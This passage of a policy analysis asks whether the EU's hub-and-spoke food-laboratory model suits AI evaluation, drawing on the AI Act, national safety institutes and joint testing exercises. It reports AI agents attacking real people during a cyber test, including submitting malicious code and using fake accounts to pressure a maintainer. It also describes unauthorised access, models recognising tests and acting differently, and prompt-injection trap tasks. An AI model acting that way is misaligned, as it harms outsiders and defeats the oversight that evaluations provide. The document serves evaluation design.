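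These tasks are broader than those in Article 84 and include training and workshops for national authorities, which would bring a permanent facility closer to an EURL if the Commission kept them. The Commission wanted to use the pilot to find out what expertise and equipment such a facility would need before setting one up at full scale.

The budget was €1.5 million for 24 months, according to EuroAccess's summary of the call. That is €750,000 a year for the whole of AI, while the average EURL received €441,000 in 2019 for a single field. On the EU's usual timetable for grants, the project would run from early 2025 to early 2027, so the Commission may be waiting for the project's recommendations before it designates anyone.

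Developers have much better shared facilities. The EU and the Member States fund testing and experimentation facilities where companies can try out AI in realistic settings such as hospitals, farms and cities. The European Commission puts their total budget at over €220 million, almost 150 times that of the pilot. The sums aren't strictly comparable, because the facilities provide physical test sites and run for longer. Authorities might be able to use some of the equipment, but a facility whose main customers are developers would have the conflict of interest that Article 93 of the Official Controls Regulation forbids for EURLs.

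### What the Joint Research Centre does in AI

The JRC mainly supplies research on AI and has no reference role there like the ones it holds for GM food and feed additives. For example, the European Commission said the AI Office planned to draw on a JRC project to clarify what counts as a general-purpose model.

In October 2025 the Joint Research Centre (2025) published studies by outside experts on how to evaluate general-purpose AI models, covering properties such as computing power, capability, behaviour and reach. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) addresses a question with legal consequences, because a model with such capabilities falls under the AI Act's stricter rules on systemic risk. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) examines what benchmarks can contribute.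 The studies do not necessarily reflect the Commission's position. They are closer to the research that comes before a reference method than to the method itself.

The JRC also hosts the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, which opened in Seville in 2023. It mainly helps the Commission enforce the Digital Services Act, for instance by examining how large platforms choose what to show their users. This experience could help with the AI Act, since the Omnibus put AI systems built into very large platforms and search engines under the AI Office.

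The JRC could still become a testing support structure. The 2019 law lets the Commission designate one of its own facilities, and the JRC was the only EU body that could apply to join the pilot. The Commission would then once again supervise a laboratory it also runs. It would also enforce the rules for general-purpose models, so a developer facing a fine might doubt a test result from inside the Commission.

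### National institutes and their network

Outside the EU, the best-known public evaluators are the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). UK AISI belongs to the British government's science and technology department. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which also produces reference materials for chemists. Both concentrate on the most capable models. Neither had a legal power to demand access to models when it was founded, so both have relied on agreements with developers. Private evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research have similar arrangements.

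These institutes do some of the work of all three tiers. They develop methods like an EURL, advise their governments like an NRL, and run tests like an official laboratory. They have had little need for routine laboratories below them because there are so few models to test. No laboratory above them checks whether their results agree.

AI evaluation bodies have a network of equals, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. UK AISI (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The AI Office represents the EU, and France is the only Member State with a seat of its own. A network modelled on the NRLs would need to bring in the other 26 Member States.

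The United Kingdom coordinates the network, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*, but the other members don't have to follow its methods. Members also have national interests. NIST (2026) writes that CAISI will use the network's discussions to advocate for both US interests and good measurement science. An EURL's host may have national interests too, but the law requires it to be impartial.

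The network has started to agree on methods. In December 2025 its members met industry and technical organisations in San Diego to discuss automated evaluations, and reached what NIST calls a preliminary consensus. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* discusses that meeting, and the network published a best-practice document in 2026. CAISI had also released draft practices for automated benchmarks for public comment. Like the criteria of the European Network of GMO Laboratories, these texts are not binding by themselves.

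### The joint testing exercises

The network has run at least three joint testing exercises, which are the nearest thing in AI to a proficiency test. The first two took place in November 2024 and February 2025, according to UK AISI. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes an early exercise on how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led that exercise.

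The third exercise, whose results came out in July 2025, tested agents. Every member of the network except the United States took part. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The purpose of the exercise was to learn how to test agents, not to rank models or institutes. The report identifies the models only by letters, so outsiders can't repeat the tests on the same models. The models tested are also much weaker than today's, so the results are more useful as evidence about testing than about AI.

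Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The institutes prepared 156 tasks in English and translated them into eight other languages. Some tasks were harmful requests, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless requests that contained a trap, such as a file with hidden instructions to send the user's private data to a stranger.

Singapore ran the main tests on two models acting as agents. The institutes then judged the records of what the agents had done in the languages their staff knew, and two other models judged the same records. The larger tested model behaved acceptably in 33% to 57% of tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one in 14% to 35%.

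One judge model differed from the human verdict in 15% to 36% of tasks, and the other in 23% to 41%. With 156 tasks per language, that is roughly 23 to 64 different verdicts in each language. When an agent began a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question, the human judges failed it for having started, while some of the judge models passed it because it had not finished. The judge models were usually more lenient than people, though both were stricter in Mandarin Chinese.

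Seah and colleagues treat the human verdicts as the standard, but people also disagreed with each other, for instance about whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name. Three institutes checked Singapore's verdicts in English. Outside English, different institutes judged different languages, so a low score in Hindi might come from the agent, the translation or a strict judge.

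The pass rate also mixes safety with skill. In some of the harmless tasks, an agent failed if it refused to help or couldn't operate the tools, even if it did nothing dangerous. A more skilful model could therefore score higher without being any safer.

UK AISI led the hacking part of the exercise and ran the tests with Australia and the AI Office. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) also describes the AI Office's role. They gave two models 119 puzzles in which the agent has to find a hidden piece of text by breaking into a program or decoding a file. Seventy-nine puzzles came from a benchmark called InterCode. The other 40, which were much harder, came from Cybench, in a version prepared by CAISI, the US institute, which did not otherwise take part.

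The three institutes first agreed on a common setup, with ten attempts at each puzzle. Each then changed different settings, one at a time, to see how much the results depended on them.

| Setting | What the institutes changed | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature, which controls how random the model's output is | From 0.55 to 1.15 | One model's average score on InterCode fell by about 39%; the other was barely affected |
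| Limit on the amount of text the model may process | From 2.5 to 5 million tokens (pieces of words) | Almost none |
| Instructions to the agent | Two versions with more guidance on reasoning | One model fell from 67.5% to about 62% on InterCode, but there was no significant effect overall |
| Tools | Removed direct access to one of two programming tools | Slightly lower scores; one model used about 120 times as many tokens on InterCode |

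Temperature barely affected the model whose other settings already limited how random its output could be. Two institutes could therefore report the same temperature but test under different conditions. A written test procedure would have to fix all of these settings, just as a method for measuring fat has to name the solvent.

One model solved 45 of the 79 InterCode puzzles on some attempts but not others. The uncertainty in the success rate shrank over the first five attempts and then levelled off. The fraud and leak results came from one run per model and language, so part of the difference between languages may be due to chance.

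The exercise was closer to validating a method than to a proficiency test. In the rye test, 150 laboratories measured the same material by their own methods, and DTU Food scored each of them. In this exercise, one institute ran the main tests on fraud and leaks. Three institutes ran tests in the hacking part, but they deliberately varied different settings, and the main statistical analysis estimates the effect of the settings, not of the institute. The results from the common setup would have been the right ones for comparing institutes.

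The exercise also showed how easily faulty test material can distort a score. The instructions for one InterCode puzzle named a file "encrypt.txt" when it was called "encrypt.py", which directly caused four of ten attempts to fail. In another puzzle, the agent had to download a file that opened in an ordinary browser but that the test computer couldn't reach, and both models failed all ten times. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. Some of those attempts would have failed anyway, and a more capable model might have found a way around the fault. Seah and colleagues recommend checking that every task can be solved, and considering whether to leave out results from tasks that repeatedly fail because of such faults. DTU Food makes a similar check when it tests ten bottles of rye before sending out the rest.

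## Whether the conditions for a hub-and-spoke design hold for AI evaluation

The joint testing exercises had several institutes test the same models, but nobody scored the institutes themselves. A hub-and-spoke design would add that step. One central body, the hub, would set methods and check results, and national bodies, the spokes, would do most of the testing. The argument for copying this design from food control rests on seven premises:

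1. Several bodies measure the same property, and it matters if they disagree.
2. They can all test a common sample that stays the same.
3. The hub knows at least as much as the spokes and can examine what it tests.
4. Methods last long enough to repay the cost of validating them.
5. There is enough testing, in enough places, to need spokes.
6. The hub is independent of the companies whose products it tests.
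7. Someone can catch an error at the hub before every spoke repeats it.

Food control meets most of these conditions fairly well. AI evaluation meets some of them, and whether it meets a given condition often differs between general-purpose models and the many products that contain AI.

### Evaluators who disagree

It is often unclear whether two AI evaluators have measured the same thing, whereas two food laboratories testing for a mould toxin are measuring the same molecule even when their results disagree.

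Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, for example, found that OpenAI's model could threaten real systems but did not succeed against "fully hardened targets". In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported that the same model had broken into Zero Energy, the institute's hardest simulated company network, in every completed run. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the network as having strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in.

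Both findings may be correct, because "hardened" can mean different things. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the British test network had automated protection but no human or AI defenders. One Windows security feature was off because it worked badly in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest updates.

A faulty router setting also let the models forge connections that seemed to come from inside the network. They could then reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines, a step the designers had meant to require. This made the test easier than planned, so the result is weaker evidence that the models could break into a network as secure as the one intended. The error matters less for comparing models, because the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, presumably with the same router setting.

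The time and budget an evaluator allows can change a score just as much. GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra both succeeded in every run on Zero Energy, but the median run took 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra and 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra. If another institute had stopped every run after 24 hours, GPT-6 Astra would have succeeded less than half the time and GPT-6.2 Astra at least half the time. According to Zorz, UK AISI also expects that a bigger budget or better supporting software could improve the results. The joint testing exercise found that scores can be just as sensitive to other settings.

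Even the wording of a question can change an evaluation's result. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) placed seven models in a simulated attack on a software developer and questioned them about it separately. Six often went ahead with the attack even though they answered that it would harm real people. When the researchers asked only whether the developer was real, they found clear evidence of a mismatch between answers and actions in just three models.

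This variety can be useful. A dangerous ability may appear only with one set of tools or one kind of instruction, and a single prescribed method could miss it. That is a good reason not to require everyone to use the same method all the time. But a difference between two evaluators' results is informative only if someone can tell whether it comes from the method or from a mistake, which requires at least one test in common, as in the pesticide rounds.

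Whether disagreement matters depends on who acts on the result. Once the high-risk rules for products apply, national authorities will be able to reach different decisions about the same software. The AI Office alone enforces the EU rules for general-purpose models, so disagreement between two institutes causes confusion but not conflicting decisions within the EU.

### A sample that stays the same

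AI offers better test material than food in one respect. A model is a file, so it can be copied exactly and doesn't decay at room temperature, whereas no two bottles of rye are identical.

The difficulty is keeping all evaluators on the same version of a model, because companies update their models, sometimes without changing the name. UK AISI tested two checkpoints (versions saved at different points) of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack. The earlier one completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and the later one in 6 of 10, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. Two evaluators testing "Mythos Preview" could therefore have reported quite different results without either making a mistake.

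Ten attempts are also too few to be sure that the later version is better. If both versions had a true success rate of 45%, their results would differ by three or more successes in about a quarter of such comparisons. A hub would have to specify the number of attempts as well as the version.

Test questions are harder to preserve than the model. Once they are public, they can end up in the training data of later models. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on a security benchmark called ExploitBench but only 39.0% on a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The older vulnerabilities may have been in the model's training data, or the newer ones may be harder, and the two scores are not enough to tell which explanation is right. Food laboratories do not have this problem, because testing one batch of rye does not affect later batches.

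A model can also recognise that it is being tested. The best evidence comes from an incident at UK AISI in July 2026. The institute had given AI agents a hacking challenge with open internet access. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of those runs to Claude Mythos 5. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it.

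Järviniemi and colleagues then tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios based on the incident. They counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. They also read the models' written reasoning for statements that their tool results were fabricated, which was true in this simulation.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Stated that tool results were fabricated |
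|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Under 10% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Under 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |

Recognizing a test can bias a model's result in either direction. A model that thinks nothing around it is real may attack more readily than it otherwise would, so the 32% for GPT-6 Astra could be too high. The researchers left this model out of their reconstruction of the original incident for that reason. But a model that suspects its conduct is being tested may behave better than usual. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of such a test in only 2% of runs. The newer Claude models raised it much more often and attacked much less.

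Their low scores may therefore reflect better training, better recognition of tests or both. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about the explanation. The problem is wider than one study. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that Claude Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main set of behaviour tests.

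The clinical laboratories that did better on declared blood samples than on disguised ones behaved differently when they knew they were being tested. Unlike a blood sample, an AI model can also behave differently when it is being tested.

Evaluators can still be compared with each other. If every national body runs the same frozen model in the same simulated setting, the model's recognition of the simulation should affect all their results about equally, and any remaining differences will come from the evaluators. But they could then agree closely on a wrong figure for the model's behaviour in real use, just as laboratories that share a faulty method can agree on the wrong amount of cadmium. The risk is lower for tests of ability, because a model can't break into a network just by guessing that it is simulated, though it can hide a skill it has.

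### What the hub knows and what it may see

An EURL is usually as well equipped as the laboratories it guides, and it can analyse the whole sample. An AI hub would probably know more than most national bodies too, but much less than the developers.

Computing power is a smaller obstacle to running tests than it may seem. A median GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy cost $168. At that price, the €441,000 that an average EURL received in 2019 would pay for well over 2,000 runs. Building and securing the network costs extra and requires specialists whom AI can't yet replace. When METR, a private non-profit evaluator, asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If such specialists are scarce, one strong team is better than 27 weak ones,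 which supports a hub.

Access is a more serious problem. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but the three reviewers had only the company's internal report to work from and called their work "relatively lightweight". They could check whether Anthropic's argument was coherent, but could not repeat the tests behind it. For an EURL, this would be like approving a laboratory's results after reading only its paperwork.

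Anthropic provided much more information for METR's next assessment, which covered the risks of using AI to automate AI research. The company shared a private version of its risk report and extensive other data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. The two reviews show how far an evaluator's evidence can depend on what the developer agrees to provide. Because they cover different risks, they don't prove that more access led to a more critical finding.

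A hub with good access may still be unable to pass on what it learns. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its conclusions in a related assessment, saying that the information could help other developers progress faster (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). An EURL publishes its methods and validation reports, so NRLs can question them. If an AI hub could share only its conclusions, the spokes would have to take them on trust.

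Evaluators have already found partial solutions. For the study of the July incident, a few researchers at UK AISI and Anthropic could read the complete transcripts, and a larger group saw redacted versions. A hub and its spokes could do the same if a few people in each national body had clearance. The AI Act also lets the AI Office evaluate general-purpose models, so a hub working on its behalf would not depend only on a developer's goodwill.

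For most products, the gap is smaller. A hub that tests recruitment software needs the program, realistic job applications and people who understand employment. It can learn a lot without knowing how the underlying model was trained.

### How long a method lasts

Validating a food method takes months or years, but laboratories can then use it for a long time. A fixed-term EURL designation lasts at least five years. AI models change much faster than food methods or EURL designations.

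METR measures their progress by time horizon, the length of task, in the time a skilled human would need, that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. If that pace held, a designation of five years would span about 17 doublings:

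60 months / 3.6 months = 16.7

The pace has changed before. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, gives three earlier estimates of it:

| Estimate | Time to double | Doublings in five years | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run pace, as of August 2025 | 210 days | 8.7 | About 400 times |
| 2024 | 185 days | 9.9 | About 900 times |
| 2025, up to August | 135 days | 13.5 | About 12,000 times |
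| November 2026 | 3.6 months | 16.7 | About 100,000 times |

Public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's newer tasks. Another 16.7 doublings would take them to tasks of about 2.8 million hours, or 1,400 years of full-time work for one person. Nobody could time a human on such a task, so the measure would become meaningless long before the designation ended.

On these figures, a fixed set of tasks soon becomes too easy. If validation took six months, the usual limit for EFSA's opinion on a GM plant, models could by the end handle tasks about three times as long as at the start. UK AISI has seen this with its simulated networks. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the older network, in April 2026, and by December two models had solved a much harder replacement.

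But 17 doublings do not mean that every method has to be replaced 17 times. Equal steps in time horizon are not equally hard for a model. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that the step from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

A long time horizon on software tasks also does not prove that a model can do equally long work in an ordinary job. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimates based on METR's measure with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At a success rate of 80%, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam is a commentator who argues against forecasts of very rapid progress, and the companies' tasks differ from METR's. Still,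 the gap is too large to treat the doubling time as a schedule for AI in general, or for recruitment software in particular.

Part of an evaluation method can also stay in use when the tasks are replaced. The method includes rules for how many times to run each task, which tools to allow, how to grade an answer and how to check that a task can be solved. METR kept time horizon as its measure while adding much longer tasks. The pesticide rounds likewise change the crop and the list of pesticides but keep the same σ. An AI hub could validate its procedures for use over several years and replace the tasks at least once a year.

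Having a hub prescribe a test procedure works only where the procedure is reasonably mature. Tests for signs of misalignment are "still nascent", according to UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment*. If a hub prescribed one now, national bodies might spend years repeating a poor test. For now, a hub should leave such methods to research and standardise only the reporting, so that others can see exactly what an evaluator did.

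### Enough work for national bodies

Food needs testing in many places because an inspector in Denmark, for example, can't wait for every wheat sample to travel to one laboratory in another country. An evaluator can test a general-purpose AI model from anywhere with a secure connection, and only a few companies build the most capable models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a single METR exercise on misaligned AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Twenty-seven national laboratories would add little to such an exercise.

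Additional testing sites could also add danger. UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers during the July incident and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. The institute then paused its riskiest cyber tests until about the end of September while it tightened internet access and introduced live monitoring, with support from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026)). Every additional site that ran such tests would need similar protection, and a small national body might not notice an agent's attack until much later.

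The case for spokes is stronger for products, though perhaps less obvious than it is for food. A central team could test much software remotely, but it would need people who can read job applications in Estonian or judge whether a Portuguese hospital has installed a device correctly. National authorities will also have to defend their decisions in their own courts, which is easier with an expert nearby.

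The high-risk rules don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so nobody yet knows how many products authorities will want tested. It makes sense to start with a few national bodies and let other countries use them, as Luxembourg can use a Belgian food laboratory. Requiring every Member State to set up a body in every field would be premature.

### Independence from developers

The law requires an EURL to be free from conflicts of interest, but AI evaluators often work on terms that developers have agreed to. For the October review, Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part. It redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes after the company's feedback and kept its conclusions. Outsiders could know this only because METR explained it. For the November assessments, METR secured the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether important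 findings depended on the redacted material.

Developers can fairly answer that evaluators need their help. Without it, UK AISI could not have tested models with safeguards off or read the models' full reasoning. Cooperation also improved the study of the July incident. The two sides still published separate analyses, and their disagreement over the newer models' conduct is public.

Food control also depends on companies, for example to supply detection methods for GM plants. This is acceptable because the law fixes the company's duties in advance and the company can't stop the JRC from publishing its report. An AI hub would need similar rules that give it a right of access, set fees that don't depend on the result, and allow redaction only for a short list of reasons. Someone other than the developer should decide whether those reasons apply.

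A hub inside the AI Office would be free of commercial pressure, but it would need outside review for the same reason the JRC's laboratories do.

### When the hub makes the mistake

A hub that sends out a faulty method can affect every laboratory's results, while a single laboratory's mistake affects only its own. In food, NRLs can notice that a method doesn't work when they use it, and a certified reference material can show that a consensus is wrong.

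One supplier can repeat the same fault across tests. In 2026 Anthropic found four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems, all during tests built by the same evaluation partner. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed the fourth incident. The company came across the missing transcripts while preparing files for METR, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

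The last step is encouraging because preparing for an outside review was enough to reveal a gap in the company's own search. But it happened months after the earliest known incident, which was in January.

National bodies might share a supplier even without a hub. The American company SpecterOps helped UK AISI build Zero Energy, and SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI* offers dozens of ready-made test networks to other organisations. Buying a ready-made network saves each evaluator a great deal of work, but two evaluators that buy the same one can get the same result because they share its faults. Their agreement would then be poor evidence that the result is right.

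Several independent bodies would be less likely to share one error, but an error made by only one of them might not be noticed. A hub can reduce shared errors and still catch individual ones if some spokes rebuild each test from the written design before it goes out. If a second team had built Zero Energy separately, its router would probably have worked properly. The models would then have had to get in another way, and that difference would have led someone to check the original router.

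More openness would also help, up to a point. If the hub publishes its software, anyone can look for faults, but any tasks it publishes may end up in the next model's training data. The best compromise is to publish the software at once and the tasks only after the hub has retired them.

A fault could still leave the spokes without tests, as UK AISI's pause shows. Even a two-month gap, like the one between EURL hosts in 2018, is more than half the doubling period of METR's time horizon. An AI hub would therefore need a second body ready to take over its most important tests.

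### Three other structures

Hub and spoke is not the only way to organise evaluation, and for general-purpose models it is probably not the best.

| Structure | Suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One central institute | Dangerous tests of a few models | No equal to check its results |
| A network of equals | Early research on methods | Members can ignore what they agree on |
| Several specialised hubs | Fields that need different experts | Problems that fall between fields |
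| One hub with national spokes | Many products in many countries | A mistake at the hub spreads |

A single institute needs only one secure laboratory and one agreement with each developer, and it can act quickly because it doesn't have to prepare national bodies for every new test. But the Zero Energy result depends heavily on details of the setup. A government would be unwise to base a major decision on one such test by one team, so a central institute would need at least one rival with the same access.

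The members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science are equals. They can try different methods and learn from the results, which is valuable while nobody knows the best way to test for misalignment. But no one has the authority to score the members or follow up on a poor result. The members could give that job to one institute, or rotate it, without creating a new body.

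Specialised hubs would each cover one field, as EURLs do. One institute could lead on hacking and another on misalignment, and each could review the other's work. Evaluators have already begun to specialise, so this design would require fewer new institutions than a hierarchy.

The July incident shows how a specialised hub could miss an important finding. UK AISI was testing how well models could hack, and the most important finding was that one of them attacked people it was not supposed to attack. A hub responsible only for testing hacking might have recorded nothing more than a failed attempt at the task. Specialised hubs should therefore share complete records of their tests, not just scores.

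For general-purpose models, two or three specialised hubs that repeat each other's most important tests seem the best choice. That would be few enough for developers to grant them deep access and for governments to protect the laboratories. For AI products, however, national bodies have useful work to do, and a hub could give them tests and check that their results agree.

### A test round for recruitment software

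Suppose twelve national bodies test software that ranks job applicants, and the Commission has designated a hub for this field. The hub builds a ranking program on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. It sends each body the same program file with a digital fingerprint, a short code that would change if anyone altered the file. It also sends a test harness, software that feeds applications to the program and records its rankings.

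The bodies have to measure how often the program prefers a man to an equally qualified woman. The harness uses pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex, and the program should give both the same score. The hub adds a fault so that the program favours the man in 20% of pairs. The model may already have some bias, so the hub runs the finished program on many thousands of pairs and adjusts the fault until the overall rate is 20%. This rate is the assigned value, and the hub doesn't need the participants' consensus to establish it because the hub set the rate itself.

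Each body measures the program twice, once with the hub's harness and once with its own routine method. It uses 400 pairs each time, drawn at random from a large pool or written by its own staff. With 400 pairs, chance alone gives a standard deviation of two percentage points:

√(0.20 × 0.80 / 400) = 0.02

The hub therefore sets σ at 2 points for its own harness. It sets σ at 3 points for the bodies' own methods, because their applications will differ. Three invented results show how the scores work:

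| Body | Hub's harness | z-score | Own method | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 21% | 0.5 | 22% | 0.7 |
| B | 20% | 0.0 | 11% | −3.0 |
| C | 29% | 4.5 | 28% | 2.7 |

Body A passes both parts. Body B can run the hub's test but finds only about half the bias with its own. Its staff may have shown the applicant's sex only through first names, which sometimes had no effect on the program's output. Body C gets nearly the same wrong answer with both methods, so the likely cause is something the two methods share, such as an altered copy of the program or a wrong setting. The hub can check the fingerprint first. With only the second measurement, the hub would have seen a merely questionable score for Body C and might have blamed its method.

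Before the round, two of the twelve bodies rebuild the harness from the hub's written instructions and try it on a practice program with a different fault. If their results differ from the hub's, nobody sends anything out until the difference is explained. The two bodies change every year so that all twelve learn to check the hub.

The hub must also deal with the possibility that the model recognizes the test. Applications in matching pairs look artificial, and a model might rank them more fairly than real ones. The hub can mix the pairs with ordinary applications and check the model's written reasoning for signs that it may have recognized the test. It should also tell participants that a good score shows only that they can find this bias in this program.

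After each round, the hub retires the applications and writes new ones. But it can keep an old application and reuse it some years later with a fault of a different size. Because the application would otherwise be unchanged, the hub could find out whether the same bodies had become better at the same task.

The first round could take place before a permanent hub exists. The Commission's pilot on testing facilities should end some months before the high-risk rules for recruitment apply. A trial round between those dates, with whichever countries have a suitable team, would give authorities a chance to find their mistakes before a company's product depends on the result.
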